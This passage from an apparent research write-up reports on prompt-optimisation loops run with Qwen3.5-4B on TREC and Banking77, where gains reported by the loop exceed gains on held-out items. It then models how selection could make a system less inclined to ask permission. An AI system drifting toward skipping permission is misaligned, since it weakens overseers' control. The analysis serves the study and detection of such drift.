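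In the four runs that Hu and Tang originally planned, the Qwen3.5-4B loops that started from a good instruction had less room for real improvement.

| Task | Test items | Gain reported by the loop | Gain on separate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Stricter acceptance rules didn't help over whole runs. With 16 items, a rule based on the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and choosing a winner on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither average difference was statistically significant. A standard significance test lost 7 to 12 points of the gain on TREC because it rejected too many good changes. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop had never used did remove the average bias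 in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### From accuracy to goals

Hu and Tang measured accuracy, not goals, but we can extend the breeder's equation to a trait that the test doesn't score, such as how readily a system asks for permission. Suppose a loop adopts the winner in every round, and candidates change this trait by a normally distributed amount with mean m and standard deviation 1. If those changes have correlation ρ with the measured scores, and the two are jointly normal, the trait changes on average by

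m + ρκ per round.

With m = 0 and ρ = 0, the trait does not change on average, but the accidental changes accumulate. If they are independent from round to round, the trait typically ends up about 10 units above or below its starting value after 100 rounds. With ρ = −0.2 and K = 4, it falls by about 21 units on average over the same period, because less cautious versions score slightly better.

This derivation doesn't use capacity, convergence or realisability, and it applies equally to goals and any other trait we can measure on a scale. Random drift requires only that unscored changes keep accumulating uncorrected. Predictable drift away from what the designers want also requires a harmful m or ρ. We can estimate m and ρ by scoring the trait itself on a sample of proposed changes, including rejected ones.
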